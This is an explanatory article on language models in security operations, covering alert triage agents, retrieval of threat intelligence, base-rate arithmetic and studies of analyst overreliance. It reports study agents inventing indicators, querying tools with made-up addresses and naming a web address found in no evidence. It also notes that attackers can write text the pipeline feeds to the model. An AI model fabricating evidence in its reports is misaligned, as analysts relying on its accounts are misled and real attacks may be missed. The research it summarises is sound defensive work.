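# Language models in threat hunting and security operations, and how attackers target them

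## Security operations and the parts of a language-model pipeline

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and respond to them. In the last few years, these teams have begun using large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of writing and code and then generate text piece by piece. The models sort alerts, summarise incidents, look up reports about attackers and help search logs for intruders. Ordinary software usually surrounds the model. It fetches records and documents, passes them to the model as text, and then shows the answer to an analyst or carries out a command. Some of the text in this pipeline comes from attackers, so they can target the pipeline itself.

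### One login, from the log to the analyst

Suppose an employee's account signs in at 03:12 from a country where the company has no staff, after eleven failed attempts. The server that checks passwords writes one line for each attempt, with the time, account name, network address and result. Lines like these, from every computer, network device and application, make up the organisation's telemetry. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Their first example is a login attempt, and at this stage the sign-in is only an event.

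A small forwarding program sends the lines to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many sources and makes them searchable. The sources use different formats. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security site, gives the example of one product that labels the sender's address "src_ip" and another that labels it "sourceAddress". The SIEM has to translate both into one field and align the timestamps, or the eleven failures may seem to come after the success. The guidance also describes a company that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that hold accounts and permissions. A sign-in through either of the other two does not appear in the SIEM, so no analyst or language model that works from the SIEM will find it.

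The next step is a detection rule, which in the simplest case is a stored query that the SIEM runs every few minutes. A rule for this case might match any account with ten or more failed logins in an hour followed by a successful one from a country new to that account. When the rule matches, the SIEM creates an alert, a short record with the rule's name, the account, a severity score and links to the log lines. Other tools also create alerts, including intrusion detection systems, which inspect network traffic, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on laptops and servers.

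The alert joins a queue, and an analyst opens it. The analyst checks whether the employee is travelling, whether the address belongs to the company's own remote-access service, and whether the account did anything odd afterwards, such as set up a rule that forwards all mail to an outside address. The analyst then closes the alert as a false positive or passes it to a more senior colleague.

### Detection, triage, response and hunting

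Alert triage means deciding whether an alert produced by detection shows a real attack and how urgent it is. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) distinguish triage from detection because triage cannot recover an attack that no detection rule matched. They also cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, 100,000 alerts include ten linked to real attacks. A filter that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest still leaves analysts with about 1,000 false alarms. This base-rate problem explains why SOCs want help with triage and why a high accuracy figure for a triage tool can mean little.

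Response begins once the team concludes that it has an incident. Nelson and colleagues define an incident, roughly, as an occurrence that harms or imminently threatens information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks law or security policy. In the login case, the team would end the session, revoke the password and perhaps disconnect the employee's laptop from the network. Many organisations automate part of this with a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs prepared sequences of actions called playbooks. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that a badly configured platform can mistake normal behaviour for an incident and disrupt a working service. This risk predates language models and also applies when a model chooses the action.

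Threat hunting starts without an alert. *Unveiling the Frontiers of Cyber Threat Hunting* (Mohammed and Jamali, 2026) describes it as an active search for malicious activity that has escaped detection. If the intruder had bought the correct password and signed in once from a local address, the rule above would not have raised an alert. A hunter might still find the intrusion by checking which accounts created mail-forwarding rules this month and working back from those.

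SOCs commonly divide this work by seniority. Tier 1 analysts triage, tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 hunts for threats and handles the most serious cases. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) adds a fourth tier for the SOC manager.

### Indicators, techniques and queries

Analysts describe attackers at two levels of detail: indicators of compromise and behaviour. An indicator of compromise is a concrete trace that suggests an intrusion, such as a network address, a domain name, or the hash of a malicious file (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). Indicators are easy to search for, but they are also easy for an attacker to change. Behaviour is harder to change, and analysts commonly describe it using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists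 tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given stage, and techniques, which are methods for reaching them. The eleven failed logins fit the technique Brute Force, under the tactic Credential Access. The successful login fits Valid Accounts, which the catalogue places under several tactics because an intruder can use a real account both to get in and to stay in. Published reports and data about attackers, their methods and their traces are called threat intelligence.

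To look for any of this in a SIEM, the analyst writes a query. The language depends on the product: Microsoft's security tools use KQL (Kusto Query Language) and Splunk's use SPL (Search Processing Language). In KQL, a count of one account's sign-in attempts over the past day, by address and result, could look like this:

```
SigninLogs
| where TimeGenerated > ago(24h)
| where UserPrincipalName == "m.ortiz@example.com"
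| summarize attempts = count() by IPAddress, ResultType
```

In SPL, with the field names of an imaginary company, the same question becomes:

```
index=signins earliest=-24h user="m.ortiz@example.com"
| stats count AS attempts BY src_ip, result
```

In both languages, the vertical bar passes the result of one step to the next. Mistakes in queries written by a language model can be hard to notice, because a query with the wrong field name or time range may run without an error and return nothing, just as a correct query would if there were no attackers.

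### Prompt, context window, tools and the agent loop

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. In a security tool, it usually contains standing instructions from the developer ("classify the alert and cite the log lines"), the analyst's question, and the evidence. Developers mark these parts with labels, but the model processes them as one sequence.

The context window is the limit on the combined length of that sequence and the answer. Developers measure it in tokens, fragments of text that are often a little shorter than a word. Even a large window holds only a tiny fraction of the data in a SIEM. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of large deployments that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. If one event needs 50 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds at most 20,000 events. Something other than the model therefore has to select what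 goes into the window, and much of the engineering in these systems goes into that selection.

One way to select what goes into the context is to give the model tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can run, such as a SIEM search or a lookup in a database of known malicious addresses. The prompt describes each tool and the arguments it takes. The model can then produce structured text that names a tool and fills in the arguments, instead of an answer. The software uses whatever permissions the organisation has granted it to run the tool, and adds the result to the context.

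An agent is a language model that works this way in a loop. For the 03:12 login, the software might start it with the alert and three tools. The model requests a search of the account's sign-ins over the past month, which shows no earlier login from that country. It then requests a lookup of the address, which appears in a recent threat report. Next it requests the changes to the mailbox settings, and the result shows a new forwarding rule. With these results in its context, it generates the label "malicious" and a short justification, and the loop ends. Developers normally also cap the number of steps, because a model can repeat the same search without making progress.

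*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses this arrangement to test alert triage. Each system starts from a single alert and searches a live SIEM for evidence. A model given a fixed bundle of evidence in a single prompt can fail only by misreading it, whereas an agent can also fail to look in the right place. Every tool result also takes up part of the context window, so in a long investigation the software may have to shorten or drop earlier results, losing details that seemed minor at the time.

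### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model's training data doesn't cover last week's attack campaign, and it normally doesn't include a company's own procedures. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills these gaps by fetching documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model along with the question. Habibzadeh and colleagues present it as a remedy for missing expertise and for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models sometimes generate. A team can also add a report in the morning and retrieve it the same day, without retraining the model.

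The software prepares the collection of documents, called the knowledge base, in advance. It splits each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred tokens, often with some overlap so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Habibzadeh and colleagues note that encoder models such as BERT, which represent text but don't write it, suit this job, while GPT-type models generate the answers. The software stores the vectors in an index with the original text. Careful designs also store the text's source and date.

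When a question arrives, the software embeds it with the same model and compares the resulting vector *q* with each chunk's vector *d*. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

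Real vectors are far too long to print, but three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question "Has anyone seen logins like this one before?" have the vector q = (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The knowledge base holds three chunks:

| Chunk | Vector d | q · d | Length of d | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past case: stolen password, foreign login | (6, 2, 3) | 20 | 7 | 20 / 21 ≈ 0.95 |
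| Threat report on password guessing | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 | 8 / 9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Office policy on password length | (0, 12, 5) | 22 | 13 | 22 / 39 ≈ 0.56 |

The policy has the largest dot product, but only because its vector is long. Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes that advantage and puts the policy last. The software then takes the *k* chunks with the highest scores, the "top k". With k = 2, it copies the past case and the threat report into the prompt, and the model generates its answer from the question and those two texts. In a large knowledge base, the index usually finds the nearest vectors approximately, because comparing the question's vector with every chunk's would take too long.

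Two properties of this procedure matter for security. The model receives only the top k texts when it answers a question. A high score shows that a text resembles the question, but it is not evidence that the text is true.

Similarity search is also unreliable for matching exact strings. Two network addresses that differ in one digit may get almost the same vector even if they belong to unrelated machines. Security systems therefore tend to combine similarity search with ordinary queries. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a system that runs targeted queries on the logs to extract indicators, maps these to ATT&CK, and then adds semantically similar events to the model's context before the model writes its report. In the login case, a query would find every line with the suspicious address, and the similarity search might add a related event that no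 one thought to query for.

### What goes in and what comes out

Most of these pipelines take four kinds of input. Telemetry records what happened on the organisation's own systems. External intelligence, such as vendor reports, government advisories and lists of indicators, covers what attackers have done elsewhere. Internal documents include playbooks, network diagrams and a list of which servers matter to whom. Without them, a model cannot distinguish a payroll system from a test machine. Past cases record analysts' conclusions about similar alerts, including mistaken ones.

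The outputs differ mainly in how much happens before a person checks them. A label such as "benign" can remove an alert from the queue, and nobody will notice a wrong label unless someone samples the closed alerts. A summary leaves the decision with the analyst but influences it by what it omits. A query can have errors that are not apparent from its results, although the analyst can at least read it before running it. An action, such as disabling an account, changes the organisation's systems directly and can lock out an innocent employee. A single product may produce all of these outputs, so its permissions and the point at which a person reviews its work are much better guides to its risk than its name.

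### How widely security teams use these tools in 2026

Most SOCs now use some form of AI, but fewer than half have made it part of their routine. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners, found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% within a defined workflow and 43% outside one. These figures are an upper bound on language-model use, because "AI or machine learning" also covers the anomaly detectors that SOCs had before language models.

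Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports how security teams use generative AI, the broader class that includes language models. Of the teams surveyed, 56% used it to analyse logs, 51% to explain threats and 40% to write incident reports, but only 23% for threat hunting. Active use of any kind of AI in security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78%, and 27% of those users described their deployment as mature production. These figures are self-reported, and according to SANS Institute (2026), the training organisation that ran the survey, it had 536 respondents and fourteen corporate sponsors, including Google and Microsoft, and Bromiley works for a security company. In an earlier poll by ISC2 (2025), a professional association, 30% of 436 respondents worked in teams that had integrated AI security tools. That poll asked a different group a different question, so the gap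 between 30% and 78% does not measure a year's growth.

Interviews help explain why use is both broad and shallow. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The study included only people who had already worked with language models, so it cannot provide an adoption rate. Participants valued the models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. They blamed the models less than their own organisations' lack of readiness and people's tendency to rely too much on the output. As the technology changed, their worry also shifted from the false alarms that fill a SOC's day to real attacks that a team might miss because a model had classified them as harmless.

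## Sorting alerts and summarising incidents

An alert alone seldom shows whether an attack took place. For the 03:12 login, the analyst had to look elsewhere for the employee's travel plans and the account's later activity. Security teams call this step enrichment, and it takes up much of the working day. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. Analysts spent much of a shift copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into the next and waiting, and only a small fraction of it making the judgement that closed the ticket (the SOC's working record of an alert).

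### From an alert to a label, a severity and a summary

In the simplest design, software runs a fixed set of lookups for each type of alert and puts the results into one prompt. The university's researchers instead built an agent, which requests lookups one at a time. For a ticket about a suspicious outside address, its work runs roughly as follows:

1. It looks up the address in reputation services, which collect reports of malicious addresses, domains and files.
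2. It searches the SIEM for the internal address that exchanged traffic with the outside one around the time of the alert.
3. It searches the network's lease records for the machine that held the internal address at that moment, because machines on a large network borrow addresses and give them back.
4. It looks up that machine in the university's device register to find the owner.

An early mistake in a chain like this affects the later steps. If the search in step 3 uses the wrong time, the report may name another student's laptop. The agent's tools can only read data, so a bad run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network. On 12 of the 108 tickets analysed, the lookups returned nothing and the analyst had to supply the device, user or payload by hand.

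Once the evidence is in its context, the model generates the answer. Developers often ask for fixed fields, so that other software can read them. For the 03:12 login, an invented answer might look like this:

```
label:      malicious
severity:   high
summary:    Eleven failed sign-ins to m.ortiz, then a success at 03:12
            from an address in a recent threat report. At 03:20 the
            account created a rule forwarding all mail outside.
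evidence:   sign-in log, lines 1-12; mailbox log, line 4
next step:  end the session and reset the password
```

The label is a judgement about whether the attack is real, and the severity about how much harm it could do. Tools and people easily confuse the two. On four tickets in the university study, the firewall had already blocked hostile-looking traffic. The agent's drafts labelled it malicious, and the analysts closed the tickets as benign. Both readings make sense, since someone may well have sent an attack, but the SOC had nothing left to do about it. A separate label for blocked attempts might have removed the disagreement. Some tools also print a confidence figure, but the model may generate it the same way it generates the rest of its text. Unless someone has compared the figure with the outcomes of past cases, "90%" need not mean the label is right nine times out of ten.

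Enrichment can only add facts that some system already contains. The agent labelled 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same detection rule, which matches traffic to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. Each alert looked odd by itself, but students at this university routinely set up such tunnels, and no tool contained that fact. One of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem with a model that kept flagging nightly backups, because a large encrypted transfer at night resembles data theft. A line of explanation in the prompt may fix either case, but one about tunnels may also lead the model to mistake an intruder's tunnel for a student's.

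Extra context can also mislead the agent. In one ticket, the detection rule's documentation linked to a sample of password-stealing malware. Nothing connected that sample to the computer in question, but the agent wrote its draft as if the malware had been found there.

Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together reduced the analysts' effort and were easier to read. Invented details are hard to spot in fluent text. In one draft at the university, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup, and the analyst found this out only by asking where it came from. Attackers can write some of the text that a summary draws on, so they may also be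 able to cause omissions deliberately.

### How much the model may decide

If the model only advises, an analyst opens every alert and makes the decision, with the model's draft for reference. If the model closes alerts with human review, a person confirms each closure or checks a sample afterwards. If it closes alerts on its own, nobody looks at the ones it labels benign.

Having the model give advice appears to be by far the most common arrangement. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. People discussed triage and incident response more than any other use. But among posts describing tools already in use, only 18% were about triage and incident response, compared with 28% about writing scripts and queries. Five posts described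 handing whole classes of routine work to a model with almost no human involvement. Another poster's team let a model resolve noisy, low-impact alerts and passed only the outliers to a person.

The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't distinguish these arrangements very well. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), the agent resolves the emails it labels non-malicious and leaves analysts to review the rest. Analysts therefore see all of its false alarms but none of the malicious emails it mislabels as non-malicious.

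### A worked example with 10,000 alerts

The numbers in this example are illustrative, though the volume is realistic: according to *AI-Augmented SOC* (2025), a survey of research on automating this work, SOCs often process more than 10,000 alerts a day. Suppose that a SOC receives exactly 10,000 and that ten of them are real attacks. Its model has 95% sensitivity, which means that it flags 95% of the real attacks, and 95% specificity, which means that it labels 95% of the harmless alerts benign. On an average day, the alerts divide as follows:

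| | Model flags it | Model labels it benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| No attack | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real, is 9.5 / 509, or about 1.9%. An analyst reviewing the flagged alerts will see about 53 false alarms for each attack. The model labels 95% of all alerts correctly, but a program that labelled every alert benign would be correct for 99.9% of them.

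Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the queue. About 12% of the reported emails in Bono's random sample were malicious. The same imaginary model would have a precision of about 72% on that sample, with no change in its sensitivity or specificity. A good result on reported phishing therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on a SIEM's alert queue.

The benefits and risks depend on how the team uses the 9,491 benign labels. If the model only advises, people still have to open all 10,000 alerts. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 200 eight-hour shifts a day, which hardly any organisation could staff. If people open only the flagged alerts, the work falls to about eleven shifts a day. But nobody then checks the alerts labelled benign, so the team misses one real attack every two days on average, or about 180 a year.

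Spot checks help less than one might expect. Only about one in 19,000 closed alerts is a real attack, so a small sample will nearly always contain none. Reviewing a random 5% of closed alerts would give the team another 475 to read each day, almost doubling its work. Even flawless reviewers would find a missed attack only about once every 40 days.

The team could also set the model to flag more alerts. With 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the misses fall to one every ten days, but the flagged queue grows to about 2,000 alerts, roughly four times as many to read.

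The example leaves out one factor that lowers the risk of missing an intrusion and one that raises it. A real intrusion often sets off several alerts, so the model may miss one alert without missing the intrusion. But the model's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it mislabels one kind of attack, it will probably do so again, and an attacker who finds such a gap can use it repeatedly.

### What happened when analysts used assistants

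Analysts mostly report that language models save time, but the evidence is weak. In Reddit posts studied by Nath and colleagues, 54 of 64 opinions about efficiency were positive. One senior analyst claimed that the average time to triage an alert had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two. Of 58 opinions about reliability, 55 were negative. One poster said that after their team replaced its older automation with a language model, the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. The researchers could not verify who the posters were or where they worked, and Reddit users may be keener on new technology than other practitioners.

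In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried an agent on ten real tickets from a university SOC. The agent ran a model of about 20 billion parameters on local hardware and could query a SIEM and VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses against many security products. The researchers processed each ticket with the agent and then by hand. The agent produced its summaries in seconds, but nobody timed the analysts, so the time saved is unknown. It found relevant threat intelligence for eight of the ten tickets. In the other two, it invented or misattributed indicators, and in some instances sent made-up addresses, file hashes or domain names to the lookup tools and based its report on the results. With only ten tickets, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under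 half to nearly 100%.

The fourteen-month study is more informative, although it shares four authors with the ten-ticket one and so isn't an independent check on it. Six experienced analysts used the agent voluntarily on live tickets during the final months, and three of them accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets. Those three analysts' median times from loading a ticket to closing it were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. Before the trial, the first had estimated about 15 minutes for a usual ticket by hand, and the second 10 to 20. The third had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it is unclear whether that analyst became faster. Banstola and colleagues put the overall time saving at 30–50%, but that figure is based on the analysts' own estimates, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the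 agent look slower than it was. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid for the work.

The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text on 91% of tickets, but their final verdict matched the agent's on only 67%, and they kept its recommendation on 69%. On the remaining 34 tickets, they deleted the agent's proposed action and filed a report recommending none. They never added a stronger action. These analysts evidently treated the agent as a research assistant, using its evidence but reaching their own decisions.

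They also wanted to see that evidence for themselves. The agent handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks. The researchers then changed the software to attach a screenshot of each lookup page, which the text-only model could not have fabricated, and use rose to 47.9% of tickets over the last four weeks. The researchers made other changes in the meantime, so the screenshots may not explain all of the rise.

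These results don't measure how many attacks the analysts missed. The analysts saw the agent's draft before reaching their own verdict, so they may have agreed with it because it was correct or because it was persuasive. No independent expert rechecked the tickets.

Randomised trials can separate a tool's effect from the choices of the people who use it, but the main trials of these products come from Microsoft, which sells them. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's earlier trials, in which half of the outside participants had access to Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security staff. Participants summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote a report and worked through a guided response in a prepared environment. Analysts new to the job were 26% faster and 44% more accurate with the assistant, according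 to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. For security professionals, Microsoft claims a 49% higher content score on incident summaries. These trials date from early in the technology's development, and a prepared exercise lacks the local oddities that caused trouble at the university.

In Bono's trial of the phishing agent, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 real emails. A control group saw them in random order without any AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. A third group had the same ordering but no mention of AI. Bono calculated that if the second group had read only the flagged emails, as they would with the actual product, they would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This assumes that the agent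 makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the original sample. The gain fell to 3.1 times for an agent that caught 80% of malicious emails and was right in 80% of its malicious verdicts, in a queue where a fifth of the emails were malicious. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from removing emails from the analysts' queue.

The trial doesn't establish Bono's conclusion that this speed came without any loss of protection. With the less accurate agent, analysts and agent together would have caught 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but in a trial of this size that doesn't rule out a real loss. Bono works for Microsoft, and a later Microsoft product announcement (2026) cited "independent randomized controlled studies" for a 77% improvement in the accuracy of verdicts, the same figure that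 his trial reports.

### Overreliance and the case for unreviewed closing

Bono's trial also directly tested overreliance, the tendency to accept a model's output when it is wrong. He took malicious emails, changed the agent's verdict to non-malicious and attached a plausible reason. Analysts who saw these false verdicts missed 46% of the emails, compared with 17% for control analysts, who saw no verdict. False alarms had no clear effect. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed with it, and 48% of the controls made the same mistake. Analysts had reason to defer to the agent, since Bono had told them that its non-malicious verdicts were right about 95% of the time. But the result fits the worry of Thurner's interviewees that a reassuring label can hide a real attack.

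Bono argues from this that the agent should be allowed to close emails it labels harmless. Analysts mostly agree with such verdicts, he reasons, so having them read those emails takes time and adds little protection. But in the same data, analysts who saw a false verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails behind it, and automatic closing would miss all of these. Control analysts, who didn't see the verdict, caught 83%, which suggests that a second reader should judge the alert before seeing the model's label. The drawback is that the control analysts also called about a third of the harmless emails malicious.

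The best argument for automation is that people miss attacks too. The control analysts failed to recognise 18% of the malicious emails that the agent had labelled correctly, even though they had only 25 emails to read and a cash incentive to be accurate. A tired analyst near the end of a queue of hundreds may well do worse. A fair test would compare the model's misses with the existing team's, including attacks in alerts the team never opens, but few SOCs are likely to know how many attacks their team misses.

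Several security chiefs in the interviews thought they had too many alerts to avoid automation. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already partly automated the handling of "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. Analysts disagreed about automating further. One thought automated actions were too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

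That last argument works for locked accounts because the employee complains, but a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed until the intrusion surfaces elsewhere. A SOC that wants to close alerts without review needs another way to find its misses. One option is to plant simulated attacks in the queue. A hundred of them would show whether the model's sensitivity for those attacks is nearer 95% or 80%, which random checks of closed alerts could take years to reveal. The test covers only attacks the team thought to simulate, so it makes most sense to start by automatically closing narrow, familiar types of alert and have a person read the rest.

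## Retrieving and using threat intelligence

Security tools rely on RAG largely because a team can add new documents without retraining the model, and new vulnerabilities and attack methods appear every day. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, put the number of software vulnerabilities reported in 2025 at more than 48,000, or about 130 a day. Each has a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue. RAG also lets an analyst check the answer against the retrieved source, as Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025) point out in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Both advantages depend on several processing steps leaving the documents intact.

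### From a vendor report to stored facts

*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a useful example, a passage from a report by the security company Mandiant on the hacking group APT41. Starting on 20 January 2020, the group used one network address to try to exploit CVE-2019-19781, a flaw in Citrix devices that connect outside users to a company's applications. On the first two days, the attackers ran the command `file /bin/pwd`, which changes nothing on the device. Mandiant suggests they may have used it to confirm that the device was vulnerable and to find out what kind of system it was, so that they could later install a suitable backdoor.

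Collection software downloads such a report, strips out menus and advertisements, and splits the rest into paragraphs. It loses any evidence in screenshots at this stage unless it also reads images. *LLMCloudHunter* (Schwartz, Benshimol and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that reads both text and images.

A model then extracts the indicators, here the address and the command, along with the CVE number and the dates. Sometimes it extracts a string that only looks like an indicator. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows a model mistaking the identifier of a software change for the hash of a malicious file. Extraction can also drop the words that qualify a fact. For example, the stored record might say that APT41 "exploited" the flaw from this address when the source described only an attempt.

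The next step is to map the behaviour to ATT&CK. The Citrix passage clearly fits the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application, but other sentences require more guesswork. In an example from Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, APT41 uses the same flaw to install Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use, and then moves across the network. Their system, AUTOSIGMA, maps this sentence to three techniques. Besides the exploit, it lists Web Protocols, in which malware receives commands through ordinary web traffic, and Remote Services, in which an intruder logs in to other machines through services such as remote desktop. Both are plausible, but the sentence mentions neither a protocol nor a way of moving between machines. Unless the software stores the original sentence beside the technique, an analyst can't tell later whether Mandiant reported the technique or a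 model inferred it.

AUTOSIGMA also enriches the report by looking up the vulnerability in a collection of more than 277,000 CVE records and checking ATT&CK for tools the group has used before. This helps when a report has little detail, but it mixes what happened in the reported attack with what the group did in others.

Finally, the software splits the text into chunks and stores them. If the address and the date are in different chunks, a search may return the address alone. An address that attackers used in January 2020 may well belong to someone else by now, and the retrieved chunk would give the model no indication of that.

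### Finding the right record

Borah and colleagues tested how much retrieval helps a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 466 true-or-false statements about specific vulnerabilities and 103 multiple-choice questions about types of software weakness. The knowledge base held official descriptions of the vulnerabilities and weakness types. They compared the model's performance without retrieval, with a similarity search that returned three chunks, and with a hybrid search that also matched keywords.

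The keyword part ranks documents by the exact words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for document length. The software rescales this score to run from 0 to 1 and combines it with the similarity score:

score(D) = α · keyword(D) + (1 − α) · similarity(D)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to exact word matches. For the vulnerability statements, one version of the system also added 1 to the score of any document containing the CVE number in the question. The weighted sum can't exceed 1, so this bonus puts documents with the right number at the top of the list.

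| Setting | Vulnerability statements correct | Weakness questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.2% | 85.4% |
| Similarity search | 57.6% | 86.4% |
| Hybrid search | 62.5% | 92.2% |
| Hybrid search with CVE matching | 72.7% | Not tested |
| Context selected by hand | 82.8% | Not tested |

The model scored 59.2% in the first row by answering "false" every time, so the score reflects no knowledge. Ordinary similarity search did slightly worse, probably because CVE records use much the same vocabulary and the search returned records of the wrong vulnerabilities. Matching the CVE number exactly brought most of the improvement, with almost no extra computation. On the weakness questions, the gain from 85.4% to 92.2% is seven more correct answers.

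Even with hand-picked context, the model got about one statement in six wrong. In one recurring error, it misjudged whether CVE-2024-5022 affects Firefox for iOS, although the search had returned a record naming Focus for iOS, a different browser from the same company. Larger and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the study tested only one model.

### CyberRAG: classify, retrieve and explain

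Blefari, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *CyberRAG*, use retrieval to explain an alert. Their system starts from a suspicious web request that an intrusion detection system has flagged, and works in four steps:

1. Three small classifiers score the request, each for one type of attack. SQL injection slips database commands into an input field. Cross-site scripting plants code that runs in another visitor's browser. Server-side template injection makes the software that builds web pages run the attacker's code.
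2. A language model takes these scores and writes a search query that describes the likely attack and the request's notable features.
3. The software searches a knowledge base for that type of attack, which the researchers filled with teaching material from PortSwigger's Web Security Academy.
4. The language model checks whether the request fits the retrieved descriptions. It can change the label, dismiss the alert or search again before it writes a report.

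The search in step 3 uses maximal marginal relevance, a method that avoids filling the prompt with near-copies of one text. It picks the most relevant chunk first. After that, it repeatedly picks the chunk *d* with the highest value of

λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s)

where *q* is the query and *s* ranges over the chunks already picked. The weight λ sets the balance between relevance and diversity. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first pick is a guide to SQL injection. A near-copy of the guide has a similarity of 0.93 to the query and 0.98 to the guide, so it scores 0.651 − 0.294 = 0.357. A page on how to fix the flaw has similarities of 0.80 and 0.40 and scores 0.560 − 0.120 = 0.440. The method picks the second page, although it is less similar to the query. In threat intelligence, where many websites repeat one vendor's findings, this can save a lot of space. It doesn't guarantee independent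 evidence, since two articles can use different words and still rely on the same report.

On a test set of attack strings and harmless inputs, taking the highest classifier score was correct 84.75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.92% with the language model and retrieval, but the two were added together, so the comparison doesn't show how much retrieval contributed. A separate test found that retrieval improved the explanations, but another language model judged them. The harmless inputs for template injection were easy ones, such as names and numbers, whereas real web traffic contains plenty of harmless text that resembles code.

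Blefari and colleagues also claim in their introduction that a pilot on live company traffic cut triage time by about 45%, but their results sections don't describe the pilot. One of their sample reports contradicts itself, which shows why an analyst should read past the conclusion. The report calls a request a high-confidence match for SQL injection and cites a database delay command as evidence, but its summary lists zero SQL keywords and a "low" match with SQL syntax.

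### Drafting a detection rule

A team that has stored the APT41 report will want an alert if the same behaviour appears on its own network. Many teams write such rules in Sigma, an open format that software can translate into the query languages of different SIEMs. An illustrative draft for the Citrix command could look like this:

```
title: Command seen in APT41 probes of Citrix devices
logsource:
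  product: linux
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    CommandLine|contains: 'file /bin/pwd'
  condition: selection
```

The `logsource` part specifies which logs to search, and the `detection` part specifies what to match. This draft would translate without an error, but it may not be useful. The rule will never match if the Citrix device doesn't send its command records to the SIEM, and an attacker could avoid it by learning the same facts with a different command.

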